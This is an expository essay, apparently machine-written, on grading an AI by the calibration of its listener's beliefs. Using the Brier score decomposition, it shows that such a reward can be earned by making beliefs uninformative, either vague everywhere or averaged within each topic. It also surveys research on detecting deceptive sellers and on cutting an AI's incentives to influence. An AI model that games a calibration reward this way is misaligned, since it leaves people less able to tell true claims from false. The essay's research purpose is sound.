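# How rewarding an AI for a listener's calibration can make the listener's beliefs less informative

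## What it means to score a listener's beliefs

A scoring rule compares a set of probabilities with what happened and gives them a single grade. Meteorologists have graded rain forecasts this way since the mid-twentieth century. AI safety researchers have begun to use similar measures to grade an AI system by what happens to the beliefs of whoever it talks to. If those beliefs end up closer to the truth, the system earns a reward in training.

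A person is well calibrated when their probabilities match the frequencies, so about 70% of the claims they give a 70% chance turn out to be true. A person can meet this standard while knowing nothing about individual claims. Suppose that 40% of the claims in some set are true, and the person gives every one of them a 40% chance. They are perfectly calibrated on that set but have no idea which claims to believe. An AI rewarded for people's calibration could therefore earn the reward by making their beliefs less informative.

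### The speaker and the listener

The speaker is an AI that says something. The listener is the person, or the other model, whose beliefs change as a result. Between them lies a set of claims, each of which later proves true or false; write $y_i = 1$ if claim $i$ is true and $y_i = 0$ if it is false. The listener gives claim $i$ the probability $p_i$ before the speaker talks and $q_i$ afterwards. Let $S$ be a score that measures how far a set of probabilities is from the outcomes, so that lower is better. The speaker's reward is then the improvement:

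$$S(p, y) - S(q, y)$$

The scheme's effects depend almost entirely on the choice of $S$. The scheme also requires somebody to find out the $y_i$ eventually, so it suits forecasts, quiz questions and facts the trainer already has on file, and works poorly for claims that nobody can settle.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) scores a listener's beliefs in a simulated conversation. In one of its four tasks, one language model plays a seller who knows five features of a house, and another plays a buyer who doesn't. A third model reads the conversation and estimates what the buyer now believes about each feature. The paper's measure, belief misalignment, starts with the total distance between the buyer's beliefs and the facts at the end of the conversation. It subtracts the same total from the start of the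 conversation, then divides by the number of things the seller said. If the house has no garage and the buyer goes from 50% to 90% confident that it has one, the garage adds 0.4 before the division.

Scoring the buyer's beliefs can catch deception that a check on single sentences will miss, because a seller can mislead by leaving things out or by making a series of remarks, none of which is quite false. Twenty annotators rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.79 with their ratings, compared with 0.58 to 0.67 for three measures that judge one utterance at a time. Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a seller with belief misalignment as a penalty. Its belief misalignment was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version of the same model. Its success at the sales task was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53, though both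 figures vary a lot between dialogues.

### Why not forbid influence altogether

Informing people and deceiving them both work by changing what they believe, so the simpler policy of training the speaker to leave beliefs alone would also forbid teaching. One of the older measures that Abdulhai and colleagues tested likewise fails to distinguish the two. It adds up how far the listener's beliefs move in any direction, so it gives the same value to a lesson and a lie that move them equally far.

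*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a method for removing an AI's incentive to influence a chosen part of the world. It calls a part of the world "delicate" when designers find it hard to write a reward for it and deliberate interference with it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one of the paper's examples. The method starts from a causal diagram in which the AI's action affects the reward both through the delicate part and by other routes. The AI has an incentive to control the delicate part only if a causal path runs from the action, through that part, to the reward.

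Under a path-specific objective, an AI gains no reward by changing the delicate thing. The designers estimate how the delicate thing would have developed if the AI had taken some default action, and they compute the reward as though it had developed that way, whatever the AI really did. In their toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route yields a reward of 1. The short route yields 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long route, because its reward is computed as though the person were still in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing them.

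Some influence remains even after the cut removes the incentive for it. Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender system whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' tastes but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only where untargeted behaviour does little harm, a condition the researchers call stability.

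A second problem with using the cut for beliefs is that it removes too much. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tried the method on two small games. In one, a player who may be weak or strong bluffs by always defending, and cutting the path through the opponent's decision stops the bluff without doing other harm. In the other, the speaker sees a number and the listener has to bet on it. The speaker usually gains when the listener bets correctly, but about one time in ten it can gain more from a particular wrong bet. The speaker can gain only by influencing the listener, so when the path is cut, all its strategies are equally good, it learns nothing in training, and the listener gets no information about the number.

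Sahbane and colleagues had more success with shielding, which checks each candidate strategy for deception and rejects those that fail. With shielding, the speaker in the betting game learned to report the number honestly. But the check relies on a built-in definition of deception, which depends partly on whether the listener's belief is false. Someone has to specify which changes to a listener's beliefs an AI may cause or be rewarded for. We can call such a rule a legitimacy criterion.

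Much of the literature distinguishes legitimate persuasion from manipulation by the method used. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, separate rational persuasion from manipulation, which typically bypasses a person's rational capacities, and from deception, which aims to create a false belief. They judge particular cases by the influencer's intent, how visible the influence is, who benefits, and the relationship between the parties. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats persuasion as any influence aimed at belief or behaviour, and manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. These distinctions are hard to apply. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, and an automatic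 grader that sees only transcripts cannot easily establish intent.

The alternative is to judge influence by its result, and permit influence that moves beliefs toward the truth. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) had already adopted a similarly functional notion of deception, under which an AI can deceive without intending anything. A criterion based on results allows teaching, penalises lying, and requires only the listener's beliefs and the outcomes. But it would also allow frightening or flattering someone into a true belief, and preventing that probably takes a separate rule about methods. A less obvious problem is that it is unclear what "toward the truth" means when beliefs are probabilities and there are many of them.

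### Grading probabilities

If a listener's confidence in a true claim rises from 60% to 80%, that belief has improved. Across a set of claims, some beliefs get better and others get worse, so we need a score to tell whether the listener's beliefs have improved overall. Most of the vocabulary for these scores comes from weather forecasting.

In a hypothetical town, it rains on 40 days out of 100. The *base rate*, the share of claims in the set that are true, is 40%. A flat forecaster says 40% every day. A sorting forecaster says 70% on 40 of the days, of which 28 turn out wet, and 20% on the other 60, of which 12 turn out wet. A bold forecaster sorts the days the same way but says 90% and 10%.

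The sorting forecaster has perfect *calibration*, because 28 out of 40 is 70% and 12 out of 60 is 20%. The flat forecaster does too, but the bold forecaster does not, since it rains on only 70% of the days when it forecast a 90% chance. Höltgen (2026) points out in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that you can learn from calibrated predictions how many events will occur, but not which ones.

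*Discrimination* is the ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones. A forecaster with discrimination gives higher chances of rain on wet days than on dry ones. The flat forecaster, who gives the same chance every day, has no discrimination. *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, a user guide from the European weather centre ECMWF, gives the same example, a system that always issues the long-run average.

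Two common statistics measure these properties separately. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups forecasts of similar confidence, then averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and observed frequency, weighted by group size. The bold forecaster is off by 20 points on 40 days and by 10 points on 60 days, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen wet day got a higher probability of rain than a randomly chosen dry day, with a tie counting as half. Guessing yields 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so the bold and the sorting forecasters both get 0.75. The meteorologists' reference site *Forecast verification* therefore warns that AUROC gives no information about calibration.

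The *Brier score* responds to both properties. It goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, and the National Weather Service's *Glossary of Forecast Verification Metrics* still lists it as the mean squared error of yes-or-no probability forecasts. A 70% forecast costs 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, and the score is the average cost, so lower is better. (Allan Murphy later showed that it splits into three parts, one of which is miscalibration.)

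The Brier score is also a *strictly proper scoring rule*, meaning that its expected value is best only when the stated probability is the true one. A forecaster facing a 70% chance of rain does best, on average, by saying 70%. To see why, let the true chance be $r$ and the forecast $x$. The expected score is

$$r(1-x)^2 + (1-r)x^2 = (x-r)^2 + r(1-r)$$

which is lowest at $x = r$ and nowhere else. Plain distance, the ingredient of belief misalignment, lacks this property. When the chance of rain is 70%, saying 70% produces an expected distance of 0.42, and saying 100% produces 0.30. That does little harm in the house task, where the seller knows the facts and certainty is the right answer. For genuinely uncertain events it would push a listener toward overconfidence.

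Höltgen's umbrella example shows how much the differences matter to someone who acts on the forecasts. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day counts as a loss of 1 and getting caught without one counts as a loss of 3, so carrying one is the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. People who rely on the flat forecaster carry an umbrella every day and lose 60 over the hundred days. People who rely on the sorting forecaster carry one needlessly on 12 days and get wet on 12 others, for a total loss of 48. The bold forecaster's exaggerated numbers lead to the same choices and the same loss as the sorting forecaster's.

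| Forecaster | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Umbrella cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: 40% every day | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 | 60 |
| Sorting: 70% or 20% | 0 | 0.75 | 0.180 | 48 |
| Bold: 90% or 10% | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.202 | 48 |

### Whose calibration

These measures apply separately to the speaker and the listener, because both hold or state probabilities. Much of the work on calibration in language models concerns the speaker, such as whether 70% of a model's answers are right when it gives them 70% confidence. Even for the speaker, good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a simulated model that is well calibrated, has an AUROC of 0.71 and gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would have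 to withhold 52% of its correct ones.

A listener's beliefs about an answer can differ from the model's own confidence in it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's answers, each with an explanation the model had written, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The models' internal confidence, measured from their output probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People's estimates had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60. Their estimates were also much worse calibrated than the models' confidence, and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they trusted the answers too much. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting mistakes.

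The models in that study (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are long out of date, and newer ones may convey their doubts better. But a speaker can still have decent probabilities and leave its listener with bad ones, because the listener sees only words. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the explanations whose wording ("I am not sure", "I am sure") matched the model's confidence, people's calibration and discrimination both improved. That is a reason to reward a speaker for the listener's beliefs and not just for its own stated confidence.

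Making a listener better calibrated can bring their beliefs closer to the truth or move them further from it. Suppose the bold forecaster is the listener. If a speaker persuades this listener to say 70% and 20% instead of 90% and 10%, the ECE falls from 0.14 to 0 and the Brier score improves from 0.202 to 0.180. If the speaker instead persuades the listener to say 40% every day, the ECE also falls to 0, but the Brier score worsens to 0.240 and the listener can no longer tell a wet day from a dry one. A reward for calibration would be the same for both conversations. When does better calibration make beliefs less accurate, and would an AI in training learn to persuade listeners to give the same forecast every day?

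## How the Brier score splits, and what a calibration reward leaves out

A listener can become better calibrated by giving up a distinction between claims. This makes their beliefs less accurate overall when losing the distinction hurts accuracy more than removing the miscalibration helps. The Brier score measures both effects in the same units. It splits exactly into a reliability term (REL), which measures miscalibration; a resolution term (RES), which measures how far the listener's groups of claims differ in how often they are true; and an uncertainty term (UNC), which depends only on the base rate. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this split in 1973. It can be derived in a few lines of algebra, and *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2016) gives a much simpler derivation than Murphy's.

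### The derivation

A listener assigns a probability to each of $N$ claims, and claims with the same probability form a group. Group $k$ has $n_k$ claims with probability $f_k$, and a share $m_k$ of them is true. The base rate over all the claims is $m$.

Within a group, each true claim costs $(1-f_k)^2$ and each false one costs $f_k^2$. The average cost is

$$m_k(1-f_k)^2 + (1-m_k)f_k^2 = (f_k-m_k)^2 + m_k(1-m_k)$$

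This is the identity we used to show that the Brier score is strictly proper, with the share of true claims in place of the true chance of rain. The listener can remove the first part by changing $f_k$ to $m_k$, but the second part stays as long as the listener gives all these claims the same number, whatever that number is.

Averaging over the groups, weighted by size, gives the score for the whole set:

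$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-m_k)^2}_{\text{REL}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,m_k(1-m_k)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Statisticians often stop here, with calibration plus refinement. Confusingly, lower refinement is better. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) trace this two-part form to Frederick Sanders in 1963. They also note that refinement is the best score anyone can get by keeping the same groups and changing only the number attached to each.

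Murphy's form splits refinement once more, by comparing each group with the base rate. Since $m$ is the weighted average of the $m_k$,

$$\text{RES} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(m_k-m)^2 = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}m_k^2 - m^2$$

Refinement is $m - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}m_k^2$, which is therefore $m - m^2 - \text{RES}$. Writing UNC for $m(1-m)$, we get refinement = UNC − RES, and so

$$\text{Brier} = \text{REL} - \text{RES} + \text{UNC}$$

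Suppose a listener assigns a probability of 0.9 to 50 claims, 40 of them true, and 0.1 to another 50, 10 of them true. The groups are 80% and 20% true, so both probabilities are off by 0.1 and REL is 0.1² = 0.01. The base rate is 50%, which differs from each group's rate by 0.3, so RES is 0.3² = 0.09. UNC is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The Brier score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17.

Siegert derives Murphy's terms by comparing the scores of three sets of forecasts, rather than by repeatedly solving quadratic equations as Murphy did. The comparison is also the easiest way to remember what the terms mean. Our listener's beliefs score 0.17. Replacing each belief with the share of true claims in its group gives a score of 0.16, and replacing every belief with the base rate gives 0.25. REL is the 0.01 improvement from the first replacement. RES is the 0.09 difference between the two replacements, which is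 how much better the score is from knowing each group's share of true claims than from knowing only the base rate.

The same reasoning applies to scores that don't square the errors. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the three-part form to every strictly proper score and to questions with more than two possible answers. For the logarithmic score, another common choice, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, express the value of a grouping as the information it carries about the outcome. Our listener's two groups carry about 0.28 bits per claim by this measure, while a single group carries none. A trainer would not escape the problem by measuring miscalibration with a different score, because Foster and Hart prove that forecasts whose miscalibration vanishes under the Brier score are also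 calibrated under every other bounded proper score.

REL is hard to measure because real beliefs rarely repeat exactly. If every belief is a different number, each group holds one claim, its share of true claims is 0 or 1, and REL equals the whole score. Arnold, Walz and colleagues, in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023), call such a decomposition degenerate. The usual remedy is to put similar beliefs into bins. But *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) showed that when beliefs vary inside a bin, the three terms no longer add up to the score and two more are needed. In the paper's 4,928 forecasts of sea temperature, the three terms exceeded the true score by as much as 25% when there were few bins. With a single bin, REL came out at zero, because the average forecast matched how often the event happened.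 So a trainer who uses wide bins could miss a good deal of miscalibration.

### Four changes to one listener

Consider four things a speaker might do to the listener who says 0.9 and 0.1. It could persuade them that they can't judge claims of this kind and that about half are true, so that every belief becomes 0.5. It could tell them they are a little too sure of themselves, so that 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.8 and 0.2. It could teach them to weigh the evidence, so that they sort the claims into two equal groups that are 95% and 5% true, and believe exactly that. Or it could teach them the same sorting but leave them too sure of it, at 0.99 and 0.01. (Since 95% of 50 isn't a whole number, read these last figures as rates over many such sets.)

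| Listener | Beliefs | Share true in each group | REL | RES | Brier | Fall in REL | Fall in Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.9 / 0.1 | 80% / 20% | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.1700 | | |
| A: vague | 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.0100 | −0.0800 |
| B: corrected | 0.8 / 0.2 | 80% / 20% | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.1600 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| C: informed | 0.95 / 0.05 | 95% / 5% | 0 | 0.2025 | 0.0475 | 0.0100 | 0.1225 |
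| D: informed, too sure | 0.99 / 0.01 | 95% / 5% | 0.0016 | 0.2025 | 0.0491 | 0.0084 | 0.1209 |

If the speaker's reward is the fall in REL, it earns 0.0100 for making the listener vague, the same as for correcting or informing them, but only 0.0084 for the listener who sorts claims almost perfectly and is slightly too sure. Expected calibration error ranks the four listeners in the same order, falling from 0.10 to zero for the vague, corrected and informed listeners, and to 0.04 for the overconfident one. Yet the remaining overconfidence adds only 0.0016 to that listener's Brier score, while the vague listener's score is worse than theirs by 0.2009, more than a hundred times as much.

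Statisticians have known about the vague listener for decades, in the form of a forecaster who always predicts the base rate. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call this forecaster "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows the base rate. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, describes a range of well-calibrated experts that runs from this forecaster, who tells you only your own prior opinion, to one who is always certain and always right.

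Calibration is still useful. Foster and Hart show that the miscalibration in someone's beliefs, measured for a particular kind of decision, equals the regret they incur by acting on them. Suppose someone sells tickets that pay $1 if a claim is true. At the start, our listener would pay 85 cents for a ticket on a claim they believe at 0.9, and would lose 5 cents on average, because only 80% of those claims are true. The corrected listener and the vague listener would both refuse, so they are equally protected from this bad bet. But if the price is 70 cents, the corrected listener buys and makes 10 cents on average, while the vague listener still refuses. The vague listener misses this gain despite being calibrated, because calibration protects people from misusing the distinctions they make between claims but doesn't require them to make any.

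### Why coarsening cannot add resolution

The vague listener is an extreme case of coarsening, which means replacing several distinct beliefs with one common probability. Milder cases merge only some of the groups. It follows from the law of total variance that coarsening never increases RES.

Label each claim with the share of true claims in its group, and call this label $M$. RES is the variance of $M$ across all the claims. Now merge some of the groups, and let $H$ stand for the group a claim belongs to after the merger. The law of total variance says that

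$$\operatorname{Var}(M) = \operatorname{Var}\big(E[M \mid H]\big) + E\big[\operatorname{Var}(M \mid H)\big]$$

The left side is the old RES. The average of $M$ within a merged group is the share of its claims that are true, so the first term on the right is the new RES. The last term is the average variance of $M$ within the merged groups. It can't be negative, so the new RES can't exceed the old one, and the two are equal only if the groups merged together had the same share of true claims. When our listener's groups merge, the new RES is zero and the last term equals the old RES, 0.09.

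Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call this last term information loss. In their example, a predictor gives 0.5 to two groups of equal size, one 90% true and the other 10% true. The predictor is perfectly calibrated, but its information loss is 0.16. They say that calibration diagnostics cannot detect this loss. Recalibration cannot repair it either, because it would replace 0.5 with the same new number for both groups.

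The same merger tends to reduce miscalibration. Suppose the merged group takes the average of the original beliefs. Its error is then the average of the old errors, and the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so REL falls or stays the same. In our example the errors are +0.1 and −0.1, which cancel, so the speaker could reach perfect calibration without knowing the base rate, just by persuading the listener to average the two beliefs. If the listener had said 0.9 and 0.3 instead, both too high by 0.1, the average would be 0.6 and the error would remain. The speaker would then need to know the base rate to do better, but it still wouldn't need to know anything about any individual claim.

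If a listener's beliefs are already calibrated, losing resolution can make their decisions worse but never better. DeGroot and Fienberg call one well-calibrated forecaster at least as refined as another if we could imitate the second by adding noise to the first's forecasts. DeGroot adds that anyone choosing between two such forecasts should prefer the more refined one, whatever they plan to use it for. By this test, the informed listener is more refined than the corrected one, who is more refined than the vague one. Some pairs of forecasters can't be ranked this way, because neither is a noisy version of the other. Foster and Hart give an example of two perfectly calibrated forecasters whose order changes with the scoring rule. A coarsened belief can always be ranked below or level with the original, because it can be produced from the original by discarding information.

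### From indifference to preference

With unlimited data, we can measure REL exactly, and any perfectly calibrated listener has a REL of zero, however many or few distinctions they make. A speaker therefore gets the same reward whether it leaves a calibrated listener vague or well informed, and has no incentive to prefer either. (With few claims, the measurement itself can favour vague beliefs.) *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and Motani, 2026) identifies a more serious fault, in which a badly designed reward can give a language model more reward for answering wrongly so that its stated confidence is calibrated.

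But when two options tie, any small consideration outside the reward can settle the choice. At least four considerations could favour vagueness.

A reward for calibration alone gives a forecaster no incentive to put effort into learning more. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, measure this incentive by how much the new information improves the forecaster's expected score. Suppose a forecaster knows only that half the claims are true, but could learn to sort them into groups that are 95% and 5% true. Under the Brier score, the information improves the expected score by 0.25 − 0.0475 = 0.2025, which is exactly the RES it would add. Under a reward for calibration alone, it improves nothing, because REL is zero with or without the information. Even a slight effort or penalty then makes learning a net loss. For a language model, that might be a penalty on long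 answers, or just the extra training it takes to find explanations that work, when "it could go either way" works immediately.

*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) shows that a proper score isn't always enough to motivate research, because the gain from research has to exceed its cost. It also shows that risk aversion can lead an analyst to misreport. In its example, an analyst believes that a project has a 75% chance of success. Reporting 75% earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. Reporting 50% earns 75 for certain, so a sufficiently risk-averse analyst reports 50%. This probably matters more for people than for AI systems, because standard reinforcement learning aims to maximize average reward.

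A speaker's own ignorance can also favor vagueness. A speaker that doesn't know which claims are true can't inform the listener, but it can still make their beliefs vague. A speaker that does know something may earn nothing by sharing it if it overestimates how much it knows. Suppose it believes it can sort the claims into groups that are 95% and 5% true, and persuades the listener of this, but the groups are really 85% and 15% true. The listener is then off by 0.1, just as at the start, so REL hasn't fallen and the speaker earns nothing, even though the listener's Brier score has improved from 0.17 to 0.1375. The speaker would have earned 0.01 by persuading them that every claim is a coin toss. Höltgen notes that calibration is harder to achieve for more informative predictions. Since every speaker has imperfect knowledge of some things, it will often find it safer to be vague about them.

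The listener can also misread the message. If the speaker says 95% and the listener believes 0.99, the informed listener of the table becomes the one who is too sure, and the speaker's reward drops from 0.0100 to 0.0084. Steyvers and colleagues found that people do tend to read too much confidence into a model's answers. But a speaker that learns from listeners' reactions could choose its words to compensate for this. People can misread vague messages too. A listener who hears "about half" and believes 0.55 has a REL of 0.0025, which is worse than the 0.0016 of the listener who hears 95% and believes 0.99. Misreading favours vagueness only to the extent that one number for everything is easier to get across than a different number for each claim, which seems likely but is an empirical question.

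Finally, the speaker may have other aims. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, model a sender whose forecasts a receiver trusts as long as they match past frequencies. For processes with stable long-run behaviour, they prove that a sender who knows the true chances can pass this test by blending the truthful forecasts in any way that stays right on average. They apply this to a financial platform that knows the market has a 95% chance of rising on half of the days and a 5% chance on the other half. Precise forecasts help the platform's reputation, but vague ones keep users on the site longer as they look for more information. For some weighting of these two aims, the platform does best by announcing 85% and 15%. On a 95% day it says 85% eight times out of nine and 15% the ninth time, and it does the reverse on a 5% day. Both figures are then perfectly calibrated.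 For example, the market rises on 85% of the days when the platform says 85%. A user who believes these forecasts has a Brier score of 0.1275, compared with 0.0475 if the platform had given the truthful ones.

The platform's case also shows that a speaker can have reason to inform people even when the calibration reward gives it none. Jain and Perchet find that the more weight the platform puts on its reputation, the more precise its best forecasts become. An AI that earns a separate reward for useful answers might likewise inform people. The algebra shows that informed and vague listeners earn the same calibration score if both are perfectly calibrated, and that a little miscalibration is enough to make an informed listener score below a vague one. How strongly this pushes the speaker toward vagueness in practice depends on the costs, what the speaker knows and what else it is trained to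 do.

### The local version

An AI that told people every claim had a 50% chance of being true would be easy to catch, but one that worked topic by topic would be harder to catch. Suppose that 50 of our listener's claims are about drugs and 50 are about diets. The listener initially assigns a probability of 0.9 to 40 of the drug claims, of which 32 are true, and 0.1 to the other 10, of which 2 are true. They assign 0.9 to 10 of the diet claims, of which 8 are true, and 0.1 to the other 40, of which 8 are true. The totals are the same as before, but 68% of the drug claims are true, compared with only 32% of the diet claims.

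Now the speaker persuades the listener that about two-thirds of claims about drugs hold up, that about a third of claims about diets do, and that it is hard to say more. The listener then gives every drug claim a probability of 0.68 and every diet claim a probability of 0.32. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, both overall and within each topic. This follows from Bröcker's proof that the probability of an outcome given any piece of information is calibrated, since the topic is one such piece of information. REL has fallen by the full 0.01, so the speaker gets the full reward, even though the Brier score has worsened from 0.17 to 0.2176.

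Unlike the vague listener, this one keeps some resolution, though RES falls from 0.09 to 0.18² = 0.0324. The overall AUROC falls moderately, from 0.80 to 0.68, but within each topic it falls from 0.72 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Someone who wants to know whether a particular drug works is no better off than if they knew only the topic's average.

The overall base rate is the wrong comparison here. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, encountered this problem in a tournament run for a US intelligence research agency, whose questions ranged from elections to the spread of diseases. A base rate makes sense for rainy days, but it means much less for a mixture of unrelated questions, and the calibration and discrimination terms change with it. Siegert recommends comparing forecasts with the best simple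 forecast otherwise available. In one set of forecasts of European summer temperatures, resolution on a related score was 0.079 kelvin when measured against the long-run average, but 0.043 when measured against a simple forecast based on the previous year's temperature. Almost half of the apparent resolution therefore came from information already in the previous year's figures.

For our listener, the comparable simple forecast is the topic's base rate. The listener's original resolution was 0.09. By the law of total variance, 0.0324 of that came from knowing how the topics differ and 0.0576 came from telling claims apart within a topic. After the conversation, the listener still knows how the topics differ but can no longer tell claims apart within a topic, so resolution falls to 0.0324. Checking calibration within each topic would not reveal this loss, though it would rule out a listener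 who says 0.5 to everything. Narrower topics would force the listener to keep more distinctions, but the speaker could still reduce every belief within a topic to the topic's average.

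## Theorems on why calibration measures favour uninformative beliefs

So far we have taken the share of true claims in each group as known. In practice, a trainer measures calibration on a limited number of claims, and chance moves the observed frequencies away from the true probabilities. The usual measures penalise a listener who makes many distinctions for these chance differences. A listener who assigns every claim the same probability never gets a higher error than one whose varied beliefs have the same average, and often gets a lower one. An older theorem shows that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything.

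### Calibration without knowledge

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game in which Nature picks a sequence of wet and dry days and the forecaster picks a forecasting method. If the forecaster can't randomise, Nature can make it rain on exactly the days when the method gives a chance of rain below 50%, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. If the forecaster can randomise, some method brings the stated probabilities as close as we like to the observed frequencies, whatever sequence Nature picks.

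*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof. The proof first assumes that the forecaster knows how a "rainmaker" decides the weather, including the odds of any dice the rainmaker rolls. Each day the forecaster works out the chance of rain and rounds it to the nearest 10%. A forecast of 70% then means that the chance was between 65% and 75%. Over enough such days, luck shifts the frequency by about 5 points at most, so it rains on 60% to 80% of them, which is within 10 points of the forecast. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to any strategy the rainmaker might use.

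The real forecaster doesn't know the rainmaker's strategy. But with a fixed list of possible forecasts and a fixed number of days, the game is finite, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. If a player has a good enough reply to each randomised strategy of the opponent, the theorem guarantees a single randomised strategy that is good enough against all of them. The forecaster can use it without knowing anything about the weather. Hart shows that $N^3$ days are enough for an expected error of $1/N$, so an error of 10 percentage points takes a thousand days and an error of 1 percentage point takes a million. The proof doesn't construct the strategy, though later work does. According to Hart, several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper because the result "cannot be true", and it was published seven years after the technical report.

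This forecaster has to see each day's weather before making the next forecast. Someone who judges all the claims at once can be calibrated by giving each one the base rate, as Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. Either way, good calibration is no evidence that the forecaster knew anything about individual claims.

### What luck costs an informed listener

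On a limited set of claims, the informed forecaster can do worse. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider claims whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster who knows these probabilities never gives the same forecast twice, so each claim is its own group, and its outcome of 0 or 1 is at least 1/3 away from the forecast. The ECE is therefore at least 1/3, and it averages about 0.48 no matter how many claims there are.

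A forecaster who always says 50% puts all claims in one group, and the share of them that are true differs from 50% only by chance. The expected ECE is about 0.04 with 100 claims and 0.004 with 10,000. Even a forecaster who always says 60%, which is 10 percentage points too high, has an ECE of only about 0.1.

Putting similar forecasts into bins reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, as Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*. If we put 1,000 of these claims into ten equal bins, luck alone gives the honest forecaster an ECE of about 0.04. The forecaster who always says 50% gets about 0.013, because all 1,000 claims fall into one bin and luck averages out better over 1,000 claims than over 100.

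We can calculate how much each distinction between claims adds to expected REL. Let $T$ be the number of claims, and suppose the listener believes the true probability of each claim in a group of $n_k$, which we write as $p$ from here on (earlier, $p$ was the listener's starting belief). The group's total error, the sum of the differences between beliefs and outcomes, is then due only to chance. If the outcomes are independent, the expected square of this error is the sum of $p(1-p)$ over the group. REL divides the square by $T n_k$, so each group adds its average $p(1-p)$ divided by $T$, or about $0.24/T$ for claims between 1/3 and 2/3. A listener who correctly sorts 100 such claims into ten groups has an expected REL of about 0.024, compared with 0.0024 for one who assigns every claim their average probability. The difference is about twice the 0.01 that, as calculated earlier, a speaker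 could gain by correcting an overconfident listener.

### Averaging never raises the measured error

Hartline and colleagues prove a much more general result. Let $r$ be any list of forecasts, $y$ any list of outcomes, and $\bar r$ the average forecast. If we replace every forecast by this average, then

$$\text{CAL}(\bar r, y) \le \text{CAL}(r, y)$$

where CAL can be any of several common calibration measures. These include ECE, the version of ECE that squares the gaps (which is REL), and the binned versions of both. For ECE, the proof takes one line. With $f_k$ and $m_k$ again standing for a group's forecast and its share of true claims, and $m$ for the share over all the claims,

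$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{T}\,|f_k-m_k| \;\ge\; \Big|\sum_k \frac{n_k}{T}(f_k-m_k)\Big| = |\bar r-m|$$

The left side is the ECE of the original forecasts and the right side is the ECE after averaging.

The result also covers two measures that researchers designed to avoid grouping claims by their exact forecast. The distance to calibration is the smallest average amount by which the forecasts would have to move to become perfectly calibrated. Perfectly calibrated forecasts have an average of $m$, so forecasts that average $\bar r$ must move by at least $|\bar r - m|$ on average. If every forecast is replaced by $\bar r$, the distance is exactly $|\bar r - m|$. The smooth calibration error weights each error by a function that can change only gradually with the forecast, then takes the largest average over all such functions. One of these functions gives every error the same weight, so this measure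 is also at least $|\bar r - m|$.

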